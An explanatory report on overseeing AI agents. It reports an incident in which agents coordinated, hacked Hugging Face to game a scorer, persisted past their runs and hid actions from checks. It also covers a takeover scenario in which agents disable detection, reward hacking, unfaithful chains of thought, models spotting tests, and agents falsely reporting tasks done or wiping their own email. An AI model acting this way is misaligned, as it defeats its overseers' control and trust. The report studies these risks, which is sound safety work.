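OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack an "outlier scenario" that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages between agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models were "operating under reduced safeguards". The company had turned off its usual filters to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The programmer Simon Willison calls the impossible tasks the "instigating factor" for all the trouble.

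OpenAI has some evidence for its view. In preliminary experiments after the incident, models were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the software and standing instructions that customers get. If the attackers had acted independently, a 100-fold drop would have cut their number from 700 to about 7. The real effect is hard to predict because most agents joined only after others had found a way in, and with so few agents looking, perhaps none would have found one.

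Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, speaking only for herself, sees the incident as a major warning, and possibly the last one this clear. She thinks it is more than halfway from the typical reward hack that was public six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test or looked up an answer, to a full AI takeover. In the takeover scenario she has in mind, agents secretly keep copies of themselves running inside an AI company and disable the systems that could detect them. They then recruit newer models as the company trains them. As the company hands over more of its work and governments come to depend on its systems, the agents gain control of both. In August 2026, she expected the most advanced agents to be capable of the first step by about the end of February 2027.

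The two sides are partly discussing different situations. OpenAI's experiments are reassuring about the products it sells, but Cotra's scenario begins inside an AI company, where models are trained and tested without many of the protections that customers' models have. The conditions OpenAI calls unusual were normal there. The first note asking for help also came from a training run unrelated to hacking, in which an agent was missing a file. Missing files and impossible requests are common in ordinary work, so it would be unwise to assume that agents will rarely encounter them.

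Some of what happened in July fits the early part of Cotra's scenario. PHASEONE10841 passed its project to a successor before its budget ran out, so the work continued after its run ended. A different model later used what earlier agents had left behind to regain access. No agent reported the others. About 7% of the transcripts contain actions that agents had successfully disguised in small tests, although their aim was to fool the scorer.

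But the agents were trying to pass a test, not to gain lasting power, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test worked. The investigators found little reasoning about hiding from people, and activity on the board fell sharply once most of the agents stopped running. Cotra believes the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators, but nobody has tested this.

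"More than halfway" is also hard to assess, because no one knows how difficult the remaining steps are. Agents would still need to form a shared aim that outlasts any single task and hide it from people for months. The incident is strong evidence that large groups of agents can organise themselves against their operators' wishes, but much weaker evidence that they would do so for a purpose of their own.

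## Why can people not read what the agents have learned?

Investigators could reconstruct much of the July incident because OpenAI's agents wrote down their reasoning in English. A network that plays chess leaves no written reasoning. Its policy consists of numbers rather than rules, and people have to work out what the numbers represent. Agents that train together can also develop signals and habits that outsiders don't know. When an agent explains itself in words, the explanation may omit what mattered or be hard to follow. These obstacles need different remedies, and a single agent can pose all of them.

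### Numbers instead of rules

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol surprised Lee and the commentators and helped win the game. Google put the chance that a person would play it at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, told Google Arts & Culture that the move went against all conventional teaching. But people can also play moves this rare. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, Lee's move 78, which helped him win the fourth game, was just as unlikely.

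Lee could say what he had been thinking, but AlphaGo could only supply a probability for each move, an estimate of who would win and the continuations it had searched. These outputs show that AlphaGo rated move 37 as likely to work, but not why the resulting positions were good. It evaluated those positions using its network's weights, and no single weight corresponds to a rule of good play.

Researchers can still test whether a network contains a particular human idea. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, did this for the version of AlphaZero that learned chess purely from self-play. When the network looks at a position, each of its 20 main blocks produces a long list of numbers, z. The researchers took concepts that an ordinary program can calculate, such as whether a player is in check or how safe the king is. For each one they fitted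 a *linear probe*, a weighted sum that should come as close as possible to the concept's value c:

w·z + b ≈ c

Researchers fitted most probes on 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. A score of 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, so a yes-or-no probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8. Each probe is only a simple sum, so if it recovers a concept, the network must already have done most of the computation.

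The probes recovered many human concepts at least in part. Their scores often stayed low for the first 32,000 of a million training steps, then rose quickly. Probes of the raw board or of an untrained network generally did much worse, so the probes were relying on what the network had learned in training. The researchers also predicted AlphaZero's evaluation from the number of pieces on each side, and the piece values in their formula were close to those beginners learn.

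A successful probe shows that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. For example, probes could recover "imbalance", a concept from the chess program Stockfish, from AlphaZero's early blocks but not from its last one. The concept also contributed almost nothing to a formula for AlphaZero's evaluation. Probes can also find only concepts that someone has defined. When McGrath and colleagues instead searched for recurring patterns without labels, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later blocks.

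Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for ideas that nobody had defined. AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. The researchers looked for a direction v in the network's numbers on which the preferred line scores at least as high as the inferior ones at every step:

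v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

Here z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from an inferior one. Among the directions that fit, the method favours those that use few of the network's numbers. Each direction it finds is a candidate concept, meaning a possible reason for AlphaZero's plan.

Most candidates were useless, so the researchers applied two filters. They first used examples to try to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves, then tested that version on new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder. About 17 in 1,000 candidates passed both filters. The second filter is a rough measure of novelty, because players may know an idea that is missing from a sample of their games.

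Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied the sequences of moves AlphaZero preferred in the same puzzles, and tried new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

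Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players of this standard look for such moves anyway. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped to settle this. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names the four grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had co-written the 2022 study, so at least one of them already knew AlphaZero's play well.

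In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where a black pawn could chase it away, then retreated it to that same square. The detour draws the pawn forward and weakens the black king's position. White can then sacrifice the queen a few moves later and gain an advantage, whereas the sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved.

No one gave the grandmasters a name or description for any concept. The researchers describe the concept behind this puzzle as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, which would fit much of strong chess. They also warn that their descriptions may be incomplete. The players seem to have learned to find some of AlphaZero's moves without anyone being able to say what the idea was.

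Chess is also an unusually easy place to try this because it has a vocabulary built up over centuries, strong programs that can check an answer, and experts who are used to learning from examples. Even in chess, findings about one network may not apply to another. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared the networks' replies in a standard opening where experts consider two moves equally good. Two networks favoured one move and two favoured the other, each giving its preferred move a probability of at least 85%.

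### Private conventions

That difference does no harm in chess, because a player doesn't need its opponent to share its preferences. It does matter in cooperative games such as the card game Hanabi, where partners need to agree. Hanabi players see everyone's cards except their own. Together they build five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. They have a limited supply of hints, and each hint tells a partner which of its cards have a certain colour or number. The game ends after three wrongly played cards.

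A hint can carry more than its literal meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of agents that use "blue" to tell a partner to play the first card from the left. This works very well when both agents learned it together. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) tested agents with partners they had not trained with. The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods and compared each agent's score with its training partner to its score with the other 11.

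| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play plus card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play plus card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play agents played almost perfectly with the partners they had trained with, but very badly with other self-play agents. In one of these new pairs, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

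*Other-play* is a change to self-play that makes such codes harder to learn. Hu and colleagues explain it with a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together through ordinary self-play settle on one of the nine, because they can then score 1 every time. But agents from separate training runs match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. The tenth lever is the only one that strangers can single out, so two agents that both pick it for that reason score 0.9.

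Other-play looks for the policy with the highest value of

E[J(π¹, φ(π²))]

where J is the team's expected score, π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged. In Hanabi, φ shuffles the colours. During training, one agent's blue may be the other's red, so "blue" can't come to mean "play your first card". The literal meaning of a hint survives the shuffle, but so do some codes. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

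The extra prediction task, in which an agent learns to judge whether its own cards are playable, helped slightly more than other-play alone. It encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards, which is the same for every partner.

Twenty members of a board-game club then played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent, compared with 9.15 points and 85% with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random start of their training, so its score with similar agents was a poor predictor of how well it would play with people.

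Even a very simple Hanabi code is hard to follow because it is arbitrary. Hu and colleagues uncovered several codes by running 1,000 games and counting which action followed each hint. Someone with enough recordings of other agents' games could do the same, but a person playing with those agents for the first time can't.

Habits can cause the same trouble as signals. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in pots and deliver the soup. In one kitchen, self-play agents learned to use only the top pot. A person would start filling the bottom pot while the agent stood waiting for soup from the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents expected everyone to walk in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

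Carroll and colleagues explain why such failures are easy to miss in games like Go. An agent that wrongly expects a human to play perfectly benefits from the error when the human is an opponent, but loses points when the human is a partner. In their example, an agent chooses a path that would earn 8 points if its partner did its part, but the partner doesn't, and the agent gets 1 point, the worst possible result.

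Other agents trained with a model of human play, made from about 16 recorded games per kitchen. In tests with 60 people, these agents did better than the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The gap was smaller than in simulation, probably because real people learned the agents' habits and worked around them.

More varied training may be another remedy, besides human data. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an Overcooked agent to handle deliberately varied conventions. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, it narrowly beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026) compared six methods with 73 people and reported the best results for one that varies both the partners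 and the kitchens. These agents are easier to work with, but not necessarily easier to understand. When an agent adapts to its partner, the partner has less need to work out what the agent will do.

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes a Facebook experiment that trained agents to divide books, hats and balls by bargaining in English. The agents first imitated human negotiations, then practised for reward. When both agents kept learning, their English broke down into lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". The reward depended on the deal, so nothing kept the sentences grammatical, and it is unclear whether the repetitions meant anything. The experiment became the best-known story about a private machine language when news reports in the summer of 2017 claimed, mostly wrongly, that Facebook had shut down two chatbots because they had invented a language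 that people couldn't understand.

Agents' language can drift when only the result earns reward, as happened in one experiment. The researchers wanted agents that could bargain with people, so they let one agent learn while the other remained a fixed imitator of human speech. They mentioned the drift in their paper and continued the research without having to shut anything down. One of them, Dhruv Batra, objected publicly that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI.

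### What a chain of thought reveals

Language-model agents usually reason in human language before they act, and their reasoning can reveal things that their actions don't. In the July incident, for example, the chains of thought showed that many agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a model's written reasoning is informative. First, a current language model does only a limited amount of computation for each token, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Second, it often writes out its reasoning on easier problems even though it doesn't need to. Leaving out an important step is difficult only when the model needs to write that step down to solve the problem. Otherwise it can, for example, follow a hint without mentioning it.

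Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and examined cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. They also trained a model in six settings where following a wrong hint earned reward. The model learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases.

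These models date from early 2025, and later ones may do better or worse. The tests involved hints that a model could use without writing out its reasoning, so they provide little evidence about plans that take hours. Agents in the July incident discussed at length which systems to attack and why.

A chain of thought can also contain a reason that didn't determine what the agent did, as apparently happened when Mythos 5 wrote that its targets were simulated. Researchers can test whether a reason matters by changing the text and seeing whether the action changes, as Fish and colleagues did with their pricing agents.

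### Words that only agents need to understand

Text can include everything important and still be hard to read. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, mixed languages in its reasoning, and nothing in its reward discouraged this. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered the model's performance.

Agents may face more pressure to compress their messages to each other than their private reasoning. Anderson notes that developers train agents to work in teams with limits on tokens and turns, which rewards efficient communication that people may find harder to interpret. Suppose an agent needs 40 tokens to explain a plan in clear English, but its teammate has learned to understand a 3-token code. The code saves 37 tokens each time and has no drawback for the team unless a person needs to read it. Hanabi's limited hints create the same incentive.

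Some training doesn't require agents to use words. Wei and colleagues had their bug-maker specify faults with tests instead of descriptions, partly because a computer can run a test but can't easily judge the quality of free-form text. Programmers can still read the tests, but rewards based on automatic checks generally give agents no reason to write well for people.

It is not yet clear whether teams of current language models are drifting towards unreadable codes. Anderson presents this as a risk of future training, and the July agents are some evidence against it so far. They used words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" in roughly their ordinary sense, and outsiders could follow many of their discussions. But these agents had reason to be clear because they were often writing to strangers who arrived later, and a team that trains together for months would have less need for clarity.

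### Are language models easier to read than game-playing networks?

A single decision by a language model is usually easier to understand than one by AlphaZero. A research team needed four grandmasters to help it learn something about AlphaZero's plans, while anyone who reads English can learn something from a language model's chain of thought. Language models also learn from human writing and already use human concepts, so people have less need to invent a vocabulary to describe what they do.

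A language model's chain of thought is text produced by a network that is as hard to read as AlphaZero's and has far more weights. The text covers one run and doesn't show what the same model would do with a different task or different teammates, which depends on the weights. A game-playing network has one advantage, since its search keeps an exact record of the moves it examined and how it rated them, while a language model's account of its own reasoning isn't guaranteed to be accurate.

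Korbak and colleagues warn that this advantage could shrink if developers reward only results, reward reasoning for looking good, or adopt new designs that let models reason in numbers instead of words. Even readable text can be too long for people to get through on their own. The three investigators already needed help from other AI agents to read the July transcripts.

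## Can the behaviour be predicted before it appears?

Even a readable chain of thought only shows what an agent has already begun to do. Before people release an agent, they need to know what it will do in situations that haven't come up yet. They can often predict where it will end up, even though nobody can foresee each move of an agent more capable than themselves. It is harder to know what the agent is really aiming for and what it will do among other agents.

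### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected his attempt at a similar story, writing, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the website Arbital, applies Vinge's problem to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't predict its every move.

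*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a proof by contradiction that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, but a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person. The proof applies only to an unaided person predicting every decision. A weak chess player can still foresee a strong player's obvious recapture, and a programmer with a copy of a program can run it and see what it does. Yampolskiy accepts that people can still predict better than chance, but concludes that AI can never be completely safe. That conclusion also requires the agent to have harmful options, since a chess program that can only move pieces on a board is harmless whatever it plays.

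The result of a game is much easier to predict than the moves. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a lead of 800 points, E is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. A spectator who guesses each of the stronger player's moves correctly half the time has about one chance in a trillion of getting 40 in a row right, but can be nearly certain who will win. The formula also fits programs far stronger than any person. AlphaGo Zero's lead of 327 points over AlphaGo Master gives an expected score of 0.87, and it won 89 of their 100 games.

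A spectator can predict who will win a chess game using knowledge that isn't contained in their predictions of the moves. *Vingean uncertainty* shows this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. The spectator writes down a probability for each move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. The spectator's predictions for the next move are then the same for both players, but the spectator expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move probably has an advantage the spectator missed if Deep Blue makes it, but is probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

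Deep Blue chooses its moves in order to win. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, compares predicting its play to being a passenger in an unfamiliar city while a friend drives him to the airport. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport, because he knows that is where the friend wants to go. One reader commented that a thermostat is no different, since its owner knows what the temperature will be tonight but not when the heating will switch on.

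The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Yampolskiy quotes, replied to Vinge in a similar way. If superintelligent agents can bring about whatever they value, then anyone who knows their makers' values can predict much about the future. But this works only if the agents end up with the values their makers intended.

### When people are wrong about the goal

In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and rewarded it with the game's score. They assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. But the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there indefinitely, hitting them each time they came back, while it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. On average it scored 20% higher than human players. Someone could have correctly predicted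 the high score without predicting how the agent would get it.

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) include the circling boat among 26 cases of surprising behaviour, most of them described first-hand by the researchers involved. They point out that the reward alone didn't determine the result. With the targets laid out differently, or without the lagoon, the boat would probably have raced. To predict the circling, the designers would have had to examine the reward and the whole course together and ask whether any route earned more reward than finishing, a question with an obvious answer once someone thinks to ask it.

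Fixing one flaw doesn't remove the others. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where each unit of a small army is a separate agent, the designers gave extra reward for damaging the enemy. Some enemy units have shields that grow back, so the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of finishing the units off. In experiments without this extra reward, teams started to win more, and the researchers thought training was going well until they watched the games. The agents had run outside the area in which they had control, and the game's built-in program had taken over and won the battles for them.

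Human judgement can fail in the same way as a written score. In one experiment, people watched video clips of a simulated claw and chose the clip that looked closer to grasping an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

Cicero, Meta's agent for the negotiation game Diplomacy, shows that a rule against lying also has gaps. Its designers made its messages match its plans, because players who lie can lose their allies' trust. When Cicero planned to betray an ally, a filter blocked the honest messages that would have revealed the plan, so it sent nothing. Afterwards it often apologised for not seeing the ally's message in time, and the ally often forgave it. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, said Cicero had probably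 learned this excuse from human games.

Experts sometimes leave out a rule because they can't imagine anyone breaking it. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained an agent to control the magnetic coils of an experimental fusion reactor. The agent held the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible, but it used coils meant for another purpose and put heavy mechanical strain on the machine, which no engineer would have done. The physicists asked the team not to do it again, and a retrained agent managed without those coils.

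Dharna and colleagues chose these cases because they were surprising, so the collection shows that such behaviour occurs in many kinds of AI, but not how often. Knowing how skilled the agents were would have helped anyone predict few of these cases. For example, a more skilled agent would still have circled the lagoon, only more efficiently.

### Superhuman programs with gross weaknesses

An agent with the right goal can still fail badly at the task it is best at. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker to exploit KataGo, a leading Go program that learned mainly through self-play. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat the attacker.

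In the main attack, the attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't react until it is too late to save the ring. People can learn to do this. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without help from a computer.

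No single Elo rating can describe this attacker. Its 97% score against KataGo implies a rating about 600 points above KataGo's, but its rating would also have to be below those of amateurs whom KataGo easily beats. An Elo forecast assumes that the next opponent will resemble earlier ones. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents gave no sign of the weakness, and self-play doesn't reveal it if neither copy tries to build such a trap.

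*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trap, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. These stopped some known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won roughly 80% to 90% of games against the defended programs, mostly with new versions of the same trick. Go should be an easy case for a defender, since the rules are fixed and the defenders knew what kind of attack to expect.

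### Why tests of one agent do not settle how a group behaves

Rare failures matter more when many agents run at once. Suppose a developer tests an agent in 1,000 independent runs and sees no misbehaviour. The true rate could still be about 0.3%, because an agent with that rate would pass all 1,000 runs one time in twenty. At that rate, if 1,200 agents run independently, the chance that at least one misbehaves is 97%. If the agents are isolated from one another, that might spoil only one run, but in July 2026 one agent's request for ideas was enough to start a message board.

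A group can also fail even if each of its members would pass every test. Anderson gives the example of hackers who used Claude for an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. One agent split the work into tasks that looked harmless, and others carried them out, so testing whether each agent refuses harmful requests would have found nothing wrong. According to Anderson, as of August 2026 the only group tests in developers' published safety reports were the vending-machine simulation and some basic tests for Anthropic's Opus 5.

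Rewards that make sense for each agent can have unintended results in combination. In a training method called PAIRED, one agent sets tasks for two others and is rewarded more when the first does much better than the second. This should produce tasks that are possible but still too hard for the second agent, which learns from them. When its developers, Dennis and colleagues, tried PAIRED on simulated robots, the task-setter seemed to detect which robot it was facing. It pushed harder against the second and made things easier for the first. According to Dharna and colleagues, who report the case, the researchers never fully established how it told them apart.

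*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves a related result about whether agents let people stop them. It starts from an older model with one agent and one person. The agent can take an action worth u to both of them, but only the person knows u. The agent can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or wait and let the person decide. The agent is *corrigible*, or correctable, if it expects waiting to be at least as good as the other two options. For example, if u is equally likely to be +10 or −8, acting at once is worth 1 on average. Waiting for a person who never makes mistakes is worth 5 on average, because that person blocks the action when u is −8.

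Real people do make mistakes. In the model, the person approves the action with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

where a larger β means more mistakes. If the agent's belief about u is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

The agent gains more from asking when it is more uncertain and when the person makes fewer errors. When σ and β are both 1, the agent waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

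Now suppose two agents each expect their own action to be worth 0.4. Each would wait if it were alone, but the two actions together are worth an extra 0.15. If one agent expects the other to act, its own action adds 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55, which is above 0.5, so it acts without asking. The same is true of the other agent, so both acting is a Nash equilibrium, although each agent is correctable alone. This can't happen if the values of the actions simply add up, however many agents there are.

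Disagreement between agents can have the same effect. In another of the paper's examples, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. If both campaigns run, 40% of the budget goes to the first and 60% to the second, and the value is split in the same way. If the other agent is switched off, each agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting, so it waits. When neither is switched off, their expected payoffs are these, with agent 1's first:

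| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both wait, agent 1 can gain slightly by acting, getting 0.41 instead of 0.39. Agent 2 then does better by acting too, and agent 1 has no reason to go back to waiting. They end up with −0.10 and 0.10, although each could expect about 0.4 if both waited. Each agent acts mainly to stop the manager from running only the other's campaign.

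These results rest on strong assumptions. The agents choose at the same moment without communicating, know each other's beliefs and can override the person. The person is also very unreliable, and with β at 1 approves an action worth 1 only 73% of the time. Halving β raises the limit from 0.5 to 1, so the agents with 0.55 would wait. If the person always chose the best option, waiting could never be worse, however the actions combined. Both examples also use agents already close to the limit. Agrawal and colleagues found the same failure with several other ways of combining the actions, and they regard simple addition as the exception. Their result is good evidence that tests of single agents can't guarantee that a group will be correctable, but it doesn't show how often real groups would resist correction.

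An earlier version of the paper has a simpler example, outside the formal model, in which two rival nations each have an AI system that responds to cyberattacks. Agrawal and colleagues give each system a payoff of 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act without waiting. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system does best by matching the other, so both waiting and both acting are equilibria. Each would also wait if the other were switched off. Testing either system alone would therefore show it to be correctable, but couldn't reveal which equilibrium the two would reach together.

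### Agents in a live setting

In February 2026, Natalie Shapira, Wendler and colleagues put six agents into an environment with much less structure than these models (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. They ran around the clock on their own virtual machines, with email, chat and lasting memory, and could rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, passed unsafe practices on to each other and reported that they had finished tasks when they hadn't.

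In one case, a researcher gave a fictional password to an agent called Ash, which someone else owned, and asked it to keep the password secret. The researcher then asked Ash to delete the email that contained the password, but Ash had no tool for deleting email. When the researcher kept pressing, Ash proposed what it called a "nuclear" option, asked for confirmation and reset its whole email setup. It lost access to its mail and had not properly checked that the secret was gone. Developers want agents to keep secrets and to follow requests. The trouble came from the combination of a missing tool, a persistent stranger and an owner whom nobody had consulted. A test of the model alone would be unlikely to include that combination.

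The agents also did less than the researchers expected. They could have scheduled their own work but very rarely did, and they kept asking for detailed instructions even when told to act independently. One agent, told to check email and respond when appropriate, repeatedly answered the same messages because it had no instructions about when to stop.

The study is exploratory and doesn't estimate failure rates. The researchers went looking for failures, gave the agents very broad permissions and ignored the software's advice against letting strangers talk to an agent. But a single example is enough to show that a failure is possible, and many people will set up such agents just as carelessly.

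### How much warning can trends and tests give?

One reply is that developers don't need to predict everything in advance. They can watch how behaviour changes as models improve and introduce agents in stages, first in simulation, then in small numbers with few permissions, then more widely. Researchers found most of the failures that Dharna and colleagues describe in this way. They saw the claw, the shields and the fusion coils during tests, and each had a simple fix.

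Large systems can also be easier to predict than their parts. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on simple computer-simulated systems whose detailed behaviour can only be worked out by running them step by step. The large-scale behaviour of these systems can still follow simpler rules that people can use to predict it. In the naming-game research, measurements of how one language model responds were enough to calculate what groups of a thousand would do. But this worked for a choice between two words, and nobody has shown that it works for agents that use tools and carry out long tasks.

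Trends predict how capable agents will be better than they predict which loopholes agents will find. In the dungeon game NetHack, Klissarov and colleagues trained agents to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down, which earlier methods had often failed to do. Their agent recorded a 40% success rate, but the researchers then found that it was staying on the first level. There it killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which made nearby monsters look like other creatures at random. When one happened to look like the Oracle, the program that checked for success counted the task as complete. The researchers suspect that their agent found this trick because it explored more effectively than earlier algorithms. None of those tested on this task had found it, so their results gave no warning, and a rising success rate would have looked like steady progress.

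Agents may also behave differently during a test. In a 2001 experiment recounted by Dharna and colleagues, Wilke and colleagues bred small self-copying programs and tested every mutant in isolation, removing any that copied themselves faster than their parents. The copying rate still rose, because the programs evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying during the test. They had no chain of thought and no plan. Selection alone produced this behaviour, because the test removed every fast copier that lacked it. Language models can recognise tests too. In 2024 Claude 3 Opus, asked to find a sentence about pizza toppings among unrelated documents, remarked that someone might have put it there to check whether it was paying attention.

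Staged testing is therefore most useful when each stage closely resembles the next, including in the number of agents and what they can access, and when failures can be seen and reversed. Someone also has to act on the results. OpenAI staff saw the first message board about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the tests continued.

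## How can people oversee agents that are faster, more numerous and more skilled?

OpenAI staff saw the first message board and let the tests continue, so ordinary human misjudgement was part of what went wrong in July. Even with better discipline, oversight would still be difficult, because agents act faster than people can respond, they produce more than people can read, and some of them do work that their supervisors could not do themselves.

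### Speed, volume and skill

Fast agents are hard to oversee because people have to notice a problem, understand it and decide what to do before they can stop it. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run continued for about another two and a half hours, so roughly nine-tenths of the delay came after the review began.

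The main obstacle for the outside investigators of the July attack was the amount of text. They had about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. Three people reading 300 tokens a minute for eight hours a day would get through 2.6 million tokens in six days, which might cover only one transcript. Wijk and colleagues therefore left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which managed subagents. This used about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript.

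The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, too much for the investigators to check thoroughly. The analysts made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and they often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also been the model behind about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed any.

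Some of their checks depended less on the analysts' judgement. To find out whether they had the right transcripts, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Random samples work well for estimating how common something is, but they often miss rare events. If one message in 1,000 revealed a dangerous plan, a sample of 100 would include none of those messages about nine times in ten.

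Skilled work would still be hard to judge even if agents were few and slow. Mathematicians could accept a 17-million-line proof because a program had checked it, but most work has no such checker. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, give law and long-term planning as examples. Only a qualified lawyer can assess legal work, and nobody has a correct answer against which to compare a long-term plan. They add that people who supervise automated systems tend to trust the output too much, tire of approving requests and gradually lose the skills they need to spot mistakes.

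Having a person approve every action is not a general solution. Suppose a company runs 1,200 agents that each ask for approval ten times an hour, day and night. That makes 288,000 requests a day. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each can handle 240 in an eight-hour day, so the company would need 1,200 reviewers, one for every agent. If software passed on only the riskiest 1% of requests, 12 reviewers would be enough, but safety would then depend on how well the software chose that 1%. Reid and colleagues suggest slipping known errors into the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

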